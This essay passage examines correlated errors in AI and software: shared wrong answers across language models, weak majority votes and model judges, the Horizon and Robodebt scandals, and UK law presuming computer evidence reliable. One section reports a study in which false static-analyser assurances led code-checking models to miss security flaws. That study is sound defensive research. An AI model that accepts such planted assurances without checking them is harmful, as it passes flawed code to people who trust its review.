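Here n is the number of offices, p is the error rate and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two offices, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always wrong together. The variance is the sum of p(1 − p) for each office and ρp(1 − p) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of offices. With ρ = 0.1, the variance is 1.96 × 10.9, or about 21, so even a weak correlation makes it nearly eleven times as large as it would be with independent errors.

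The chance that ten or more offices are wrong on the same day changes even more. This happens on about one day in 29,000 with independent clerks, and on one day in 50 with the shared program.

The effect of correlated errors depends on how the harm adds up. If each error costs £500 and every office can easily pay, the two arrangements cost the same in the long run. If one regional team can correct only ten errors a day, the shared program is much worse. But if a single error anywhere would be a disaster, the shared program is better, because at least one clerk is wrong on 87% of days. Correlation makes the total harm less predictable, which is usually but not always more dangerous.

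A shared program is also harder to judge from experience. An office that uses it for 30 days has a 55% chance of seeing no failure, and asking the other 99 offices won't help, because they all saw the same results. If each office used its own clerk, they could pool 3,000 results.

### Different models with the same wrong answer

The offices could each buy a different AI system, which would help if the systems failed on different questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do. Among the multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong, the researchers counted how often the models chose the same wrong option, which error consistency doesn't measure.

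| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than random choice would predict. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. Some pairs also agreed almost completely even though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

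More accurate AI models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The statistical model fitted to the HELM data implies that when two models from different companies are both wrong, and each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, they would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. Two hospitals that each buy the best system available may therefore end up with systems that make many of the same mistakes.

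The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates the problem. Some wrong options on a test are more plausible than others, and people who get a trick question wrong also tend to pick the same option. When the answer key is wrong, as it can be, two models that both give the true answer count as making the same mistake. This would affect the most accurate models most.

The models Kim and colleagues studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. LeGris and colleagues' newer puzzle experiment suggests that current models still fail together, but it compared only two models, so it is weak evidence about models from different developers. Kim and colleagues also cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. This supports the view that replacing many people with several different models reduces variety.

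In hiring, a repeated error can lead every firm to reject the same person. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none.

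Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and competent human recruiters would also agree about many of them, so the 20% isn't a count of errors. Kim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that shared software can benefit applicants on average, because those who do well get several offers and can choose among them. But an applicant whom the software underrates loses the usual remedy of applying somewhere else.

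### Votes and checks among models

Taking the majority answer from several models is a common way to reduce errors, and it works well when the errors are independent. If three models answer yes-or-no questions and each is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases.

Now suppose that 5% of questions mislead all three models, accounting for half of each model's errors, and that the other errors are independent. The majority is then wrong on about 5.8% of questions. Adding more models removes the independent errors but can't bring the rate below 5%, because every model votes for the wrong answer on the misleading questions.

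Unanimous answers also become less reliable. Three models that agreed would be wrong about once in 730 cases if all errors were independent, but about once in 17 with the traps. Someone who checked only the questions where the models disagreed would miss nearly all the errors that matter.

Shared errors also affect the results when developers use one model to mark another's answers. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong. A second model, the judge, gets 20 wrong, and 15 of those are among the 30. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 15 questions, the judge passes nine wrong answers. It also rejects the model's right answers to the five questions that only the judge got wrong, so it reports an accuracy of 74% instead of 70%. If the two gave the same wrong answer on only a third of the 15, the judge would pass five wrong answers and reject five right ones, and the reported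 accuracy would be the correct 70%.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Models used as judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The researchers recommend checking each judge's marks against known right answers before relying on them. A hospital that uses a second model to check the first would need to test the second model this way on its own cases.

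### When a model trusts a tool's assurance

A checking model can also go wrong by relying on another program's report. In *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026), Liu and Gao gave language models C and C++ code to check for security flaws, along with notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Each flawed piece of code had a repaired version, so the right verdict was known.

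In some tests, Liu and Gao replaced the true notes with false ones. A false assurance might be that line 12 checks that a number isn't negative, when line 12 contains no such check. The model also had the code, so it could have verified the assurance.

The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed pieces of code when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. Liu and Gao then tested seven newer models, and four of them lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. Two models in the first round were not misled, but they called most code flawed regardless of the notes.

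False alarms did much less harm. When a note claimed that repaired code still lacked a check, deepseek-chat's accuracy on that code rose from 67% to 79%. Liu and Gao explain that the alarm led the model to look for the check and find it. An assurance gave the model no reason to look, so the resulting error resembles a human omission error, like that of the nurse who takes the prescribing system's silence as approval.

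Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help, and the best instruction failed when Liu and Gao tested it again on new code. Checking each note in a separate step and then showing the model which ones were false worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 12 points when it was given false assurances. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

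The experiment shows that a language model's check of code can mostly repeat an analyser's. A manager who learns that both passed the code may think that two reviewers independently reached the same conclusion. The experiment doesn't show how often real analysers give false assurances, because the researchers wrote the false notes. It also had no human programmers for comparison.

### People make the same mistakes together

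Proponents of the continuity view reply that human errors aren't independent either. Doctors learn from the same textbooks and teachers, so thousands of them can repeat the same mistake. From the 1940s, many childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which raises the risk of sudden death. In a 2005 review, Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues found that evidence of the harm was available by 1970, about two decades before the advice changed. They estimated that acting on it earlier might have prevented over 10,000 deaths in the UK alone.

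Prejudice works in a similar way. Recruiters who have never met may all reject the same applicant because of a foreign name. Their errors might be only weakly correlated, but across 100 offices a ρ of 0.05 still makes the variance about six times as large as it would be if they were independent. Comparing a machine with 100 independent clerks therefore understates the risk from human error. A fair test would compare ρ for the machine with ρ for the people it replaces, but for most jobs nobody has measured either.

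A shared machine error also has one advantage: a developer can correct it for everyone at once, just as one update can block a crafted input. A software company can change a dosing rule overnight, whereas correcting the advice on babies meant persuading midwives, doctors and grandparents separately.

But a single correction helps only if whoever controls the system learns about the error and admits it. They also have to repair the decisions already made. In the two best-known cases of repeated machine error, this took years.

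### Horizon

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon followed rules written by programmers and used no machine learning. Subpostmasters, who run most branches as independent businesses, used it to record sales and cash, and it calculated how much money each branch should hold. If the branch held less, Horizon showed a shortfall, and the Post Office usually required the subpostmaster to pay it.

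Some of the shortfalls were false. One fault came to light in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015, when a subpostmaster recorded £8,000 in cash sent to an outreach branch. The screen didn't clear after she pressed Enter, so she pressed it again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The branch appeared to have received £32,000, so £24,000 that had never existed counted as missing. A later search found that the same fault had affected dozens of other branches over the previous five years. Other faults duplicated or lost transfers within a branch.

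The subpostmaster could recount the cash, but this only confirmed that it didn't match the screen. Finding the fault required the detailed transaction records and the lists of known errors. Fujitsu held these, so it could have found the fault when the subpostmaster could not. In 2019 the High Court also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

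At the end of each accounting period, subpostmasters also had to declare that their books balanced before they could go on trading. Those who couldn't pay the shortfall sometimes signed anyway, hoping that the error would turn up. The Post Office, which brought many of the prosecutions itself, could then charge them with false accounting as well as theft. Some honest people therefore signed false statements because of an error in the figures, and those statements then looked like evidence of guilt.

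The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports the inquiry's finding that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* instead gives about 1,000 prosecutions, 50 to 60 of which didn't end in conviction, which implies about 950 convictions. It also reports that about 236 people went to prison. The inquiry also found a real possibility that the scandal contributed to 13 suicides.

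Horizon's faults appeared in different branches over 16 years, and most branches balanced most of the time, so it doesn't quite fit the example of 100 offices that are all wrong on the same day. The failures to catch the errors were much more closely correlated than the errors themselves. Every subpostmaster who disputed a shortfall faced the same organisation, which relied on the same data and had the same reasons to defend it. If one subpostmaster's explanation failed, the next one's probably would too.

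Each dispute also looked like an isolated case. Many subpostmasters testified that Post Office staff had told them nobody else was having such trouble. A court that saw one branch with money missing had little reason to suspect the software, but a list of all the disputes would have given it an obvious reason. Only the Post Office and Fujitsu could have compiled that list. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the magazine published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. When 555 subpostmasters later sued as a group, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money resisting them.

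The case is only partly one of over-trust in a machine. Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, quotes the chair, Sir Wyn Williams, as satisfied that senior and junior employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". People who deny faults they know about aren't over-trusting the system. Over-trust better describes the judges and juries, who believed the figures and had no access to what the Post Office knew.

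The error was eventually corrected for everyone by legislation rather than by software. In 2024, a quarter of a century after Horizon was introduced, Parliament passed an Act that quashed the remaining Horizon convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland together, and Scotland passed its own. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, the government had paid about £1,731 million to over 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026, an average of roughly £120,000 each.

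The government has also announced an investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* cites a 2024 report in which the advisory firm Kroll said that one earlier program, Capture, which some branches used between 1992 and 2000, was probably faulty too.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry hasn't finished. The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, covers the harm to the victims and their compensation. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, said in July 2026 that he would publish the other five volumes together and was "still some months away" from completing them. He was warning the people and organisations he intended to criticise, who have a right to respond before publication. In mid-November 2026, the inquiry's website still listed only the first volume as published.

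### The presumption that the computer was right

The law made the subpostmasters' position worse. Courts in England and Wales presume a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out. EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses, explains that a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the other side then has to prove it was working.

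Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly and that any faults hadn't affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, the year Horizon arrived. In the February debate in the House of Lords, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a speaker argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases.

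A defendant needs evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption, and getting it usually requires access to the system. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* makes this objection, and BCS, Britain's professional body for IT, made a similar one to the ministry. According to Computer Weekly, BCS believes that Horizon defendants struggled to get system logs, error reports and documentation, and that some lower courts lack the expertise to examine complex software.

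The presumption also rests on the weak inference that a particular figure is right because the system usually works. In a made-up example, 50 of 10,000 subpostmasters steal from their branches in a year, and the software wrongly reports a shortfall at 1% of the 9,950 honest branches, or about 100. The software is right for 99% of the honest branches, yet about two out of three reported shortfalls are false. A system can therefore be very reliable overall and still provide poor evidence against a particular person.

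Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for evidence in January 2025, under a government that has since left office. In February 2026, GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reported that a minister had promised to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption. It would let a court accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

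She withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026, which left in place the presumption that computer evidence is reliable. In that day's debate, as recorded by Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, called this presumption an "absurdity" and said he had the impression that the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. He also cited a letter in which she had described stricter requirements in other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires formal tests of the systems, and India has a strict statutory procedure. Arbuthnot pointed out that their criminal courts still function.

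Changing the burden of proof wouldn't have been enough by itself. If the Post Office had been required to prove that Horizon worked, it might have called a Fujitsu witness to say so, and a subpostmaster without the error records could have said little in response. Even the proposed amendment would have let in evidence that nobody could reasonably challenge, and a court in 2005 might have put Horizon in that category. Access to the error records matters at least as much as the wording of the presumption.

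### Robodebt

In the Australian scheme known as Robodebt, the software worked as officials had designed it, but the rule it applied was wrong, whereas Horizon went wrong because its software didn't work as intended.

From 2015, the scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for longer periods, often a whole year. When the two didn't match and the person didn't supply further details, the system divided the income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt.

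The calculation is right only for someone with a steady income. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she correctly reports no income and receives benefits. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the scheme bills her for 13 × A$500 = A$6,500 that she doesn't owe.

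Testing the software for bugs would not have revealed the error in that bill. The errors also clustered among casual workers, students and others whose income varied, while people with steady jobs could be billed correctly. Even if the system had been accurate overall, the woman could not have inferred much from that about her own debt.

As with Horizon, the people accused had to disprove the figure themselves. They had to find payslips from years earlier, sometimes from employers that had closed. Officials had used averaging before the scheme, so the mistake was partly human, but automation let the government apply the method far more widely. At the peak, the government sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as staff had previously handled in a year.

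From 2017, some people won their appeals because tribunal members ruled that averaged income didn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal these rulings or change the scheme, and because the tribunal didn't publish them, other people in the scheme usually didn't know about them. Each successful appeal therefore corrected one debt, although the whole scheme used the same rule.

The government conceded in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$750 million of this. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

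### What a working computer proves

Horizon and Robodebt are strong evidence for the continuity view. Neither used machine learning, and each did more documented damage than most known failures of AI. People in authority accepted the wrong figures because they came from an official system, even though the figures weren't fluent or persuasive. The individuals who knew the figures were wrong couldn't prove it.

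But the cases also support one of the main worries about AI, which is scale. A dishonest auditor or a confused clerk could have produced a false shortfall or a false debt, but would have taken far longer to produce as many. The damage came partly from repetition and partly from the barriers to challenging the figures. Without those barriers, the first few disputes might have exposed the error, and repetition would have made it easier to find. A language model used for the same purpose would be dangerous for the same reasons, whether or not its mistakes were stranger than Horizon's.

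Robodebt also shows a weakness in asking whether a computer was "working correctly", since the Australian system was, in the sense that it applied its rule. A language model that produces a false statement has not broken down either. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, sent to the Ministry of Justice, argues that both section 69 and the present presumption are out of date because courts now receive evidence from AI systems whose outputs are only probable. Its examples include software that identifies suspects and generative AI that writes witness statements and crime reports. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by a legal reform charity, also treats AI as a reason to test computer evidence before a court accepts it.

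Police in Britain are about to rely more on such systems. Officers currently write a summary of every file that could be relevant to an investigation, and some investigations involve millions of files. The Home Office will pilot AI tools that would write these summaries and aims to extend them to all police forces in 2027, according to its announcement *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. The interim director of PoliceAI, the national centre in charge, promises rigorous testing.

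A tired officer may also overlook a document that would have helped the defence. But if all forces use the same tool to summarise case files, and it tends to leave out a certain kind of document, such as a software error log, defendants across the country could lose the same kind of evidence. A lawyer who reads only the summary would have no reason to suspect anything was missing. Comparing a random sample of the summaries with the original files could expose the pattern, and the developer could then correct the tool for every force. The police would still have to reopen the cases in which they had already relied on it.
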